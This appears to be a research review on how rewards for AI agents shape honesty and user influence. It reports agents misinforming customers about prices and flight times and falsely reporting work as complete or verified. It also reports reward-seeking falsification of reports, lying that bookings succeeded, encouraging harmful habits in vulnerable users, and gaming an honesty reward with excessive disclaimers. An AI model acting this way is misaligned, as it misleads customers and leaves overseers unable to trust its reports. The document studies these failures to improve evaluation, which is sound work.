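Asking the user for missing information works only if the user has it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., October 2026) presents tasks in which the user doesn't know some of the requirements but the agent can discover them in the project. In one example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the response was lost, so a simple retry would charge many customers twice. The user hasn't seen this pattern, so asking them how retries should work wouldn't reveal the problem.

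The TiGanEval benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The user's first instruction covers at most two of them. Eight frontier models scored 53 to 67 points lower with this instruction than with a full specification. GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, dropped from 64.1% to 10.9%, even though it had instructions to inspect the project and treat the request as evidence of what the user needed. In 21 of 100 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the agent ran a check that showed the violation but never fixed it.

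Liu and colleagues analyzed 100 real conversations between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the initial instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterward, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project but would have had to learn the rest from the user.

An outcome reward could in principle teach agents to look for this evidence, since an agent that reads the payment logs is more likely to meet the hidden requirements. The researchers suggest using their method to create training tasks, but so far they have only tested finished models. Such tasks would also balance those in HiL-Bench, where the answer is never in the files. One instruction that helped Claude Code on HiL-Bench was not to rely on answers implied by the codebase. On the payment task, an agent that followed this instruction would ignore the logs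 and question a user who doesn't know about the double charges.

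## Confirmation, honest reporting and the quality of the work

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a passing reward in τ-bench may be necessary but not sufficient for a good conversation, since an agent can earn it without getting the customer's explicit confirmation for a return. A final state can also be correct even if the agent misstated a price, claimed to have run a test it never ran, or wrote code that is hard to maintain.

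### Passing attempts that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents pass τ-bench tasks improperly. They call such a pass a corrupt success, meaning that the agent reached the right final state but broke a rule or misinformed the customer on the way. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each shop and airline task, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. GPT-5 then read every transcript, along with the domain policy and the answer key, and compared:

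- the agent's actions with the rules;
- its statements about the rules with the rules themselves;
- its claims about what it had done with its tool calls;
- the prices, times and other facts it stated with the tool results.

GPT-5 also judged whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered direct questions. Each of the six judgments is 1 or 0, and the stricter score is the product of all six and τ-bench's reward, so a single violation turns a pass into a failure.

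| Model and domain | Success | Success without violations | Pass^4 | Pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

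On the airline tasks, the share of passing runs that include a violation ranges from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral. The stricter score, which counts violations, also changes the ranking. On the shop tasks, Mistral beats Kimi on ordinary success but falls well behind it on the stricter score.

In one airline case, a customer wants to upgrade a basic economy ticket to economy. Mistral estimates the new fare at $200 without looking it up and tells him the upgrade will cost $69. He agrees to pay $69 from his gift card. Mistral then makes the change, and the airline charges the gift card $209. The answer key requires the upgrade and payment with the gift card, so the attempt passes.

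In another, a customer wants to fly from Atlanta to Philadelphia a day later than booked, in the cheapest economy seats. Kimi finds the right flights but tells him the second one leaves at 5 PM, although the tool result gives 23:00. He confirms the change and asks for his refund as a travel certificate. The booking tool rejects the certificate, and Kimi sends the $2,580 to his gift card without asking him. The flights and the gift card match the answer key, so this attempt passes too.

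Both customers said yes before the agent acted, but neither had agreed to what it did. A verifier that only checked for a yes would have missed both problems.

### How reliable the count is

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that GPT-5 had flagged. They upheld 30 of the 32 flags on GPT-5's own passes, 34 of 36 on Kimi's and 60 of 63 on Mistral's. Removing the overturned cases lowers the airline rates only slightly, to roughly 25%, 35% and 75%. They also checked a random sample of 150 flagged errors and confirmed 134.

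These checks all start from errors the judge found, so they don't estimate how many it missed. This matters most for GPT-5, which graded its own conversations. If it tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, its true rate is higher than 27%, and its lead over the other models is smaller than the table shows.

The published case studies also contain some questionable verdicts. Two of them cover the same task, in which a customer wants to add insurance to an existing booking. The analysis marks GPT-5's statement that this is impossible as correct, but marks Mistral's equivalent statement as an error. In the $69 case, it marks Mistral's original fare of $131 as invented because the record shows a payment of $161. But the new fare was $340 and the airline charged $209, a difference of $131, so the agent's figure may have been right. Both Mistral cases contain other, clearer violations,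 so they would still count as corrupt successes.

The strict score gives all violations equal weight. One of Kimi's flagged statements was that basic economy tickets cannot be modified, which left out an exception for cabin upgrades. This omission counts as much as charging a customer three times the agreed amount.

Some of the faults are in the benchmark. In one conversation, GPT-5 correctly refuses to cancel a basic economy ticket and instead offers a new booking for $186, which the airline's rules allow. The simulated customer accepts but puts the stop signal in the same message, so the agent has no turn left to make the booking. The attempt passes because the database is unchanged, and it would have failed if the agent had made the booking the customer wanted. GPT-5 did make a mistake earlier, when it transferred the customer to a human after she had refused a transfer.

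Cao and colleagues tested finished models, which had been through many kinds of training. Their results show what τ-bench's reward overlooks, but not whether training on that reward makes violations more common. Modecrua and colleagues did train on the airline tasks and counted fewer confirmation steps as an improvement, which hints that it may.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Hidden tests check what code does, but project maintainers also care whether they can read, document and later change it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, has compared the two standards twice.

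For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

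| Problem | Share of the 11 failing changes | Share of the 4 passing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the problems are about as common in passing changes as in failing ones. Three of the 11 changes with formatting or type errors passed the tests, compared with one of the four without them. On these numbers, an outcome reward would barely improve formatting, but the sample is tiny and mixes different tasks.

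In the second study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 issues. Nearly all of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The pool also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers did not know who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted for 34% of the issues would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower under the maintainers' review than under the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

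The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the issue. The last two are ordinary false positives, which better tests could catch. Code quality is harder to test because it covers problems such as needlessly long code and departures from the project's conventions. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so this kind of gap can narrow.

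METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the change after a first review. METR does not claim that the agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards, and suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

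Like the work on corrupt success, both studies tested finished models. Xiaomi's audit of models trained with and without an online grader is closer to a training experiment. It found suppressed errors and loosened validation, habits that a maintainer would object to.

### False claims in final reports

Coding agents usually finish with a message that describes what they changed and how they checked it. The developer may rely on this message to decide what to review, but hidden tests don't check it.

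*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing sets of files, some with planted defects. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file unopened. In most of these incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs where they overclaimed than in runs where they opened every file.

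*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the coding agents' final reports with the record of their work. Nine reports contained claims that the record did not support, and all nine described the work as complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. In four of the nine, the agent wrote that code worked or had been verified, although the final version had never run. In another, Qwen3.6 wrote that its web research agent was validated and that every citation worked, one round after a judge had reported no matching citations.

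Some false reports are discovered only when a user objects. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which an agent admitted that a claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. One agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup routine, but the routine discarded every SQL statement. The paper suggests that current rewards may favor correct code and messages that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. That explanation is plausible, but these cases cannot test it.

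### Honesty before and after training

A reward based only on hidden tests does not directly train an agent to report more or less honestly. It could still change the agent's reports indirectly, for example if confident reports happen to accompany successful fixes.

Khursheed and colleagues measured gpt-oss-20b's honesty before and after training in which a language model judge rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. They used MASK, which tests whether a model lies in answer to factual questions. Lying barely rose in the copies first trained to follow written rules, including a rule to be honest, compared with the original model. Earlier training may therefore partly protect honesty. But the reward did not come from tests or a database, and MASK does not cover a model's reports about its own work.

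*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a test closer to work reports. It compares an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning of models in the line of OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained each checkpoint on invented documents. In one version, the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands that the task be finished. The researchers then tested whether the model would falsify the numbers in a regulatory report, which was the only way to complete its task.

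The early checkpoint fabricated reports at similar rates under both sets of documents. At the late checkpoint, the rate depended much more on what the model believed the grader wanted. Training had made the model's honesty depend more on the reward it expected, which is different from making it less honest in general. Such a model might report truthfully in a test that seems to grade honesty and falsify its report elsewhere. But o3's training involved more than one kind of reward, so the comparison does not show which kind caused the change.

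### A reward that pays for an unchecked claim

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran a controlled experiment on a different situation, in which a model receives a reward for a statement that no program has checked. The model reads a short Python function and its specification and answers either "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails. A program runs the function on that input, and the model receives a reward of r if the result is wrong and nothing otherwise. If it answers "correct", it always receives a reward of b, because tests cannot prove that a function has no bugs.

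Half of the functions contain a planted fault. One should compute the nth term of an arithmetic progression but uses n − 2 in place of n − 1. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and rises by 2, it returns 7 instead of 9. The model can earn r by giving this input, or b by bluffing with the answer "correct".

Suppose the model's proposed inputs expose the fault with probability p. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, and a bluff earns b. GRPO reinforces whichever earns more, so honesty should survive if:

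p × r / b > 1

For one of the models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder, p was 0.735 before training. With r = 1, an honest attempt therefore has an expected reward of 0.735. Honest reporting should continue if the reward for a bluff is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, including two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They define honesty as collapsed when the model answers honestly on at most 20% of the relevant problems, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended that way. Some runs with ratios just above 1 drifted toward bluffing at first, because "correct" is the right answer for sound functions and training on those functions initially made that answer more common everywhere.

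When the ratio was below 1, honesty usually collapsed, but a model could avoid this by getting better at proving its answers before bluffing became dominant. In four puzzle runs at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four other runs, honest answers earned rewards at random, with the same average at the start, so getting better at proving them brought no benefit, and honesty collapsed in all four.

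Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of the sound functions as correct and the rest as buggy.

The models may still have represented the right answer internally when they bluffed. In one of the puzzle settings, a simple statistical readout of a collapsed model's internal activity could identify the right answer.

These were small models that gave a single answer, not agents working on a repository. The result applies when a developer adds a score for the final report and the grader cannot verify everything in it. The grader can then reward a claim such as "I found no other problems", which, like "correct", it can seldom prove. The result does not apply to a reward based only on hidden tests, because claims in the report do not affect that reward.

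### Extending the verifier to messages and confirmations

A program could check for many of these failures. In the $69 case, the verifier could compare the amount in the agent's last message before the customer's yes with the amount the airline charged. This is easier if the agent has to propose each change through a tool that records the flight, the price and the payment method. The verifier could then require every database write to match a proposal the customer accepted. Kimi's switch from the certificate to the gift card would fail this check, and so would the wrong departure time if the tool filled in the time from the flight database.

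A program can also check some claims about code. If an agent reports that its final version passes the tests, the verifier can look for a test run after the last edit. This would catch the reports in *AgentSWE* about code that was never run in its final form.

Checking for confirmation, honest reporting and quality of work makes the reward harder to earn. Zhao and colleagues removed τ-bench's check for required information because it interfered with learning the right tool calls. One solution is to reward only the final state at first and add the other checks once the agent passes often enough.

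Statements about rules are harder for a program to check because an agent can phrase them in many ways. Kimi told one customer about a nonexistent 48-hour window for free cancellation. No list of required strings would catch this. A verifier needs either a list of forbidden claims, which is never complete, or a language model that reads the message.

### Scoring a checklist

A developer can have a language model answer a list of narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall grade. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters this way in *CM2*. They had GPT-5 write a checklist for each user request in recorded conversations between users and tool-using agents, at about $0.10 per conversation.

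In one conversation, the payment on a van is above the user's $500 target. The agent passes one checklist item if its reply offers a cheaper option instead of going on to write a caption. Each item has a weight, a definition of what counts as a pass and a reference to its evidence in the recorded conversation. This one has a weight of 0.2, which the agent can earn only after satisfying an earlier item.

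The weights for each request add up to 1, and the reward is the average over all requests. An agent that satisfies every item for the first request and items worth 0.7 for the second earns 0.85. Some items are mandatory, and the conversation stops if the agent fails one.

The training set had 8,000 conversations and more than 5,000 tools. None of the tools actually ran. A language model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, simulated most of their results and also judged the checklists.

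| Benchmark | Imitation of the same conversations | Checklist reward |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, multi-turn | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 |

Training with checklists gained about 8, 10 and 13 points over supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded conversations. Zhang and colleagues had no working databases from which to compute a pass/fail reward, so they did not train a version on one, and the gains do not show that checklists work better. Checklists are therefore most clearly useful where no outcome verifier exists.

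τ²-bench mainly checks final states, so the gains also don't show whether the agent became more honest or asked for confirmation more often. A checklist rewards only what its items mention, and GPT-5 wrote the items from what the original agent had done. An agent that quoted $69 for a $209 upgrade would therefore lose credit only if an item covered the price's accuracy. The user's messages also came from the recording, so the user could not react to a false statement.

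### Errors that a model judge adds

A judge that makes random mistakes slows learning and can destabilize it. Zhang and colleagues compared one reward for the whole conversation with separate rewards for each request or each step. With rewards for each step, the agent learned faster at first, but training collapsed earlier and more severely. They attribute this to noise. In a conversation with five requests, one wrong verdict on an item weighted 0.2 changes the overall reward by only 0.04. With rewards for each step, the same mistake directly changes which steps training reinforces.

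Combining many strict checks also makes a clean attempt more likely to fail. Suppose a developer rewarded an attempt only if it passed all six judgments of Cao and colleagues, and each judgment wrongly failed 3% of clean attempts. If these errors were independent, about 17% of clean attempts would get a reward of 0. A checklist with partial credit avoids this, but an agent can then earn most of the reward despite a serious violation, such as charging the wrong amount.

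Systematic mistakes are worse because the agent can learn to exploit them. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, earlier research found that language model judges can rely on signs such as confident closing language. Such a judge would reward the agent for reports that sound finished, like the nine unsupported ones in *AgentSWE*.

Rewarding honesty directly can fail in the opposite direction. *CheatBench* (2026) describes a training run that Anthropic rolled back after its agents learned to game an honesty reward with excessive disclaimers. Similarly, the code models called sound functions buggy when the reward for the honest answer was too high. An agent that adds "I may have missed something" to every report rarely makes a false claim, but its warnings no longer help the developer decide what to check.

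Behavior that a judge approves in training may also fail to carry over to other situations. Khursheed and colleagues used a Claude model to reward answers that followed their written rules, including the one about honesty. Earlier training on documents and examples had lowered the rate of lying on MASK, but after this reward stage the rate returned to about its original level.

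## Whether the reward gives the agent a reason to influence the user

A developer could let customers score the agent instead of using a program or a language model judge. If a customer asks an airline agent to move her from a Tuesday flight to a Thursday one, a program can compare the final database with a target that has her on the Thursday flight, or she can rate the agent from 1 to 10. Both scores are high if the agent rebooks her properly and she knows it. But her rating depends on what she believes when the conversation ends, so the agent can also raise it by changing her beliefs.

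Suppose the rebooking tool is down and all eight attempts fail. In six of them the agent admits this, and the user rates it 3. In the other two it claims that she is booked, and she rates it 9. The database comparison gives every attempt 0, so GRPO learns nothing from them. If her ratings were the reward instead, each false claim would get an advantage of +1.73 and each honest answer −0.58. Training would then reinforce the false claims as strongly as it reinforced the two correct fixes among eight attempts at the date bug.

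The database reward avoids this partly because the developer sets the target before the conversation starts, and nothing the agent says can change it. If the agent talks the customer into flying on Friday or paying for a better seat, the final database won't match the target and the attempt earns 0.

The verifier also ignores the customer's opinion, so praising her choice of destination earns the agent nothing unless it changes the pass rate.

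The customer can still affect the result through the information she gives, such as a reservation code, and through any agreement the agent needs before it acts. Getting these helps the agent earn the reward, so the reward favors influence that moves her toward the target. For example, an agent that steers a simulated customer back when she drifts from her scenario will pass more often.

A fixed target therefore removes the agent's incentive to change what the customer wants or to make her think the work went better than it did. But it doesn't penalize flattery, and the corrupt successes in the previous section show that it doesn't prevent misinformation.

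### Training on the customer's rating

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on simulated ratings. One of the training environments is close to the example above. A user asks for help booking a flight, a hotel, a restaurant or an event. The agent calls the booking tool, which always returns an error that the user can't see. A second language model plays the user and rates the agent's messages from 1 to 10.

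The agent was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the researchers took the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely without needing pairs of answers to the same message. They then collected new conversations with the updated model for the next round.

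Users tended to give low ratings when the agent mentioned the error, and the agent learned three ways to avoid mentioning it:

- It claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- It cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- It carried on as if it had never called the tool, for example by asking for more details.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the agent from learning to lie about bookings, but the reward still gave it an incentive to influence users, and it learned to steer them away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

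In another environment, users discussed personal problems such as gambling or drinking, and only 2% rewarded the agent for encouraging the habit. The agent learned to recognize that 2% from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model. A booking agent wouldn't need to single out vulnerable users, because no customer can see the tool calls.

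The experiment used no real users, and a tool that always fails is unrealistic. The error message in the published example also told the agent not to suggest buying tickets, which may have encouraged it to talk users out of booking. But problematic behavior increased during training, and the researchers found similar increases in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They did not train a version on database states, which would have earned every attempt 0 in this environment. The contrast with a database reward therefore relies on the argument above and has not been measured.

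### When any completed sale counts

The argument holds only if the target specifies the right transaction. If the verifier accepts any transaction, the reward depends on whether the customer decides to make one, and the agent can influence that decision.

Suppose 40 of 100 callers want to book a flight and the other 60 only want to compare fares. An honest agent makes 40 bookings, while one that invents a deadline also gets 15 of the 60 to book. If every booking earns a reward of 1, inventing the deadline raises the average reward from 0.40 to 0.55. If the agent instead earns 1 for matching a target database state fixed for each caller, inventing the deadline lowers the average from 1.00 to 0.85, because the target for the 60 is an unchanged database.

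El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a simpler version of this incentive with sales pitches. A model read a real product description and wrote competing pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose the one they preferred. In one method, they trained the model to imitate the winning pitches. In a second, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They then compared each trained model with the original on 1,024 new products and had GPT-4o look for pitches that misrepresented the product.

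| Model | Training | Win rate above 50% | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | not applicable | 0.91% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches | 0.08 points | 1.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches and comments | 0.52 points | 1.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | not applicable | 2.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches | 6.26 points | 2.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches and comments | 5.93 points | 2.60% |

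Misrepresentation rose in all four training runs, but the increases are small. The rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more pitches among 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from training on winning pitches alone and the deception figure from the method with comments.

Three extra misleading pitches could account for at most 0.3 points of Llama's improvement, so most of it must have come from something other than false claims. People also preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with comments, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. The results fit the prediction that rewarding sales encourages misrepresentation, but they are weak evidence of how strong the effect is. They also come from single messages, whereas a booking agent can keep pressing a customer who hesitates.

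### When the customer has to do part of the work

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer has to change settings on their own phone, so the agent can't succeed without influencing what the customer does. This influence serves the customer's goal, since the reward depends on whether the phone works at the end. The reward restricts the outcome the agent can steer the customer toward, but not how it persuades them. An agent gets the same reward whether it persuades the customer to restart the phone by explaining why that should help or by falsely warning that they'll lose all their photos.

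The simulated customers probably need little persuading, because Barres and colleagues designed them to use their phone tools only when the agent asks. In some tasks, the customer plays someone with little technical knowledge, which makes clear instructions more important. A customer who distrusts the agent or refuses to restart the phone during a call would be a better test of persuasion. Agents trained on the existing tasks would mostly learn to give good instructions.

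Whether persuasion serves the customer also depends on who writes the target. Barres and colleagues note that their framework could cover competitive tasks, such as negotiating a subscription. If a customer called to cancel and the target were a renewed contract, the agent would earn its reward by talking the customer out of cancelling. The target would still be fixed in advance and easy to check, but it would represent the company's goal instead of the customer's.

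### When the customer changes their mind

A fixed target can also penalize an agent for helping. Suppose the customer who wants to fly on Thursday doesn't know that the Friday flight is $150 cheaper. The agent mentions it, and she chooses Friday. The answer key still lists the Thursday flight, so the attempt fails.

If the agent normally passes 90% of the time and one customer in five would switch after hearing about the cheaper flight, mentioning it lowers the pass rate to 72%. Training would then teach the agent not to mention the cheaper flight. This also influences the customer, because the agent controls what she knows when she chooses. The effect should be small in τ-bench, where the simulated customers follow detailed scenarios and seldom change their minds. Some scenarios, like Mei Davis's, also settle such choices in advance.

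A developer could instead update the target to match the customer's final request. But that would bring back the incentive to pressure her, because the agent could earn the reward by talking her into Friday for no good reason. A compromise is to accept Friday only if the agent told her the correct fares before she switched. That requires the verifier to check the messages as well as the database.

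Real people often disagree with a reward based on a fixed target about whether the agent succeeded. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then judged whether it had succeeded. They considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and other qualities were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

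Some of the conversations in the first group may have ended well in a way that the answer key leaves out. But the participants couldn't see the database, so they may have missed a wrong booking in others. A correct refusal earns 1 even though the customer leaves without what they asked for. The survey shows that the two measures disagree, but it doesn't establish which is right in a given conversation. An agent trained on the participants' verdicts would have the same reason to hide its mistakes as the agent that Williams and colleagues trained.

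### What users notice that tests miss

Users' reactions still contain information that a fixed target can't provide, because users know what they meant and notice problems that nobody thought to test. The Qwen Team makes this case in *The Verification Horizon* with records of senior software engineers using a coding assistant at work. These engineers rarely gave scores, but their next message often revealed what they thought of the last response. For example, "no, revert it" clearly rejects the response, and repeating the request in different words rejects it less directly.

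A Qwen model labeled these reactions in 125,528 trajectories with 535,737 rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's full response. Excluding the rounds in which users first described the task, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users mostly moved on to the next request when the work was good and complained when it wasn't. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the work and 21.1% about misunderstood requests.

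The labeling model also recorded whether each reaction was fair. For example, if a user rejected work that correctly followed the instructions, the reaction counted as negative but unreasonable. This label could also flag undeserved praise, such as thanks for a booking that never went through. But the team removed long tool results before labeling, and these may be the only evidence that a claim was false. The training formulas also use only the positive, neutral and negative labels, not the fairness label.

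The team trained a model on these conversations in three ways. The simplest imitated every response equally. The second gave praised responses a little more weight and criticized ones a little less. The third, Span-KTO, imitated the neutral parts and trained on each stretch of praised or criticized work with a version of the algorithm that Williams and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Equal imitation | Span-KTO |
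|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench, an internal set of coding tasks | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench, which tests instruction-following in coding | 62.3% | 67.4% |

Both methods used the same conversations, so the gains come from how each used the feedback. Training that ignored criticized responses averaged 37.2% on three SWE-bench benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for training that imitated every response, so even work that users rejected evidently contained steps worth learning.

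The feedback also improved behavior that a pass/fail reward doesn't measure. On SWE-bench Verified problems that the models failed to solve, an automated judge scored the Span-KTO model 26.5% higher for communication and 34.5% higher for efficiency. The team didn't compare Span-KTO with reinforcement learning on test results, so the experiment doesn't show which source of reward is better.

This training gave the model less opportunity to manipulate users than the booking experiment did. The engineers could inspect and run the code, whereas a customer can't look inside an airline's database. The model also learned from recorded conversations, so it couldn't try new ways of pleasing the engineers and earn a reward for the ones that worked. The team hopes to train each new model on feedback from the previous model's conversations. That would create an opportunity for manipulation, because any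 misleading habit that users liked could grow from one model to the next.

The team considers users' judgments relatively robust because they reflect how useful the work was, but whether they do depends on when users give them. In the booking experiment, users rated the agent before they could discover that they had no ticket. A rating given after the trip would be harder to inflate with a false claim, though it would take weeks to collect and would also reflect delays and bad weather.

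### Whether agents learn habits that suit only simulated users

Training an agent to make bookings usually requires a simulated customer, even when the reward comes from the database. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o play every customer during reinforcement learning. A fixed target gives the agent no reason to flatter the customer, but it still rewards the agent for exploiting the simulator's quirks. For example, if the agent asks for "all relevant details", a language model with a written scenario might recite most of it, while a person would mention whatever came to mind.

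Zhou and colleagues compared people with 31 simulators on the same tasks. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and complain less. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%, and lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or characters, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complex instructions. Prompting GPT-5 mini to act more like the participants brought some of its habits closer to theirs but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

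Results also depend on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks. It succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also recruited people to attempt 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with participants from the United States. On tasks where it had failed all five, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of this increase from zero is expected, because an agent will tend to do better on another try at tasks chosen because it failed them five times in a row.

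The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its results with the simulator also predicted its results with the second group less accurately. An agent trained only with such a simulator might get little practice with the customers it already serves worst.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off topic, lose patience, or send incomplete messages. They still provide everything the agent needs, so a failure isn't due to missing information. Off-topic customers caused the most trouble, lowering success on τ-bench from 45.5% to 39.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 41.4% to 32.3% for a large Qwen3 model. With impatient customers, all five models apologized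 much more often, which used up steps and could make the customer angrier. Agents also transferred difficult customers to a human so often that Shim and colleagues left out the eight tasks where a transfer was the intended solution.

To test what a small model learns from cooperative customers alone, they then trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to imitate successful conversations about booking trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants. A second version learned from conversations with equal shares of the four difficult behaviors.

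| Customer in the test | Trained on cooperative customers | Trained on difficult customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Wanders off topic | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Loses patience | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |

The first version did well with cooperative customers, the kind it had trained on, but scored 30 points lower when customers asked for something impossible. In these conversations, small models trained on cooperative customers also repeated lookups of the same tool documentation more often than untrained models did. Training on difficult customers closed most of the gap without hurting results with cooperative ones.

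This is the most direct evidence here that an agent's habits can depend on the customers in its training. But the agent was trained by imitation, so the result doesn't show how strongly an outcome reward would reinforce the same habits. Simulators also played the difficult customers in the test, and the second version may have learned to handle the particular ways simulators are difficult.
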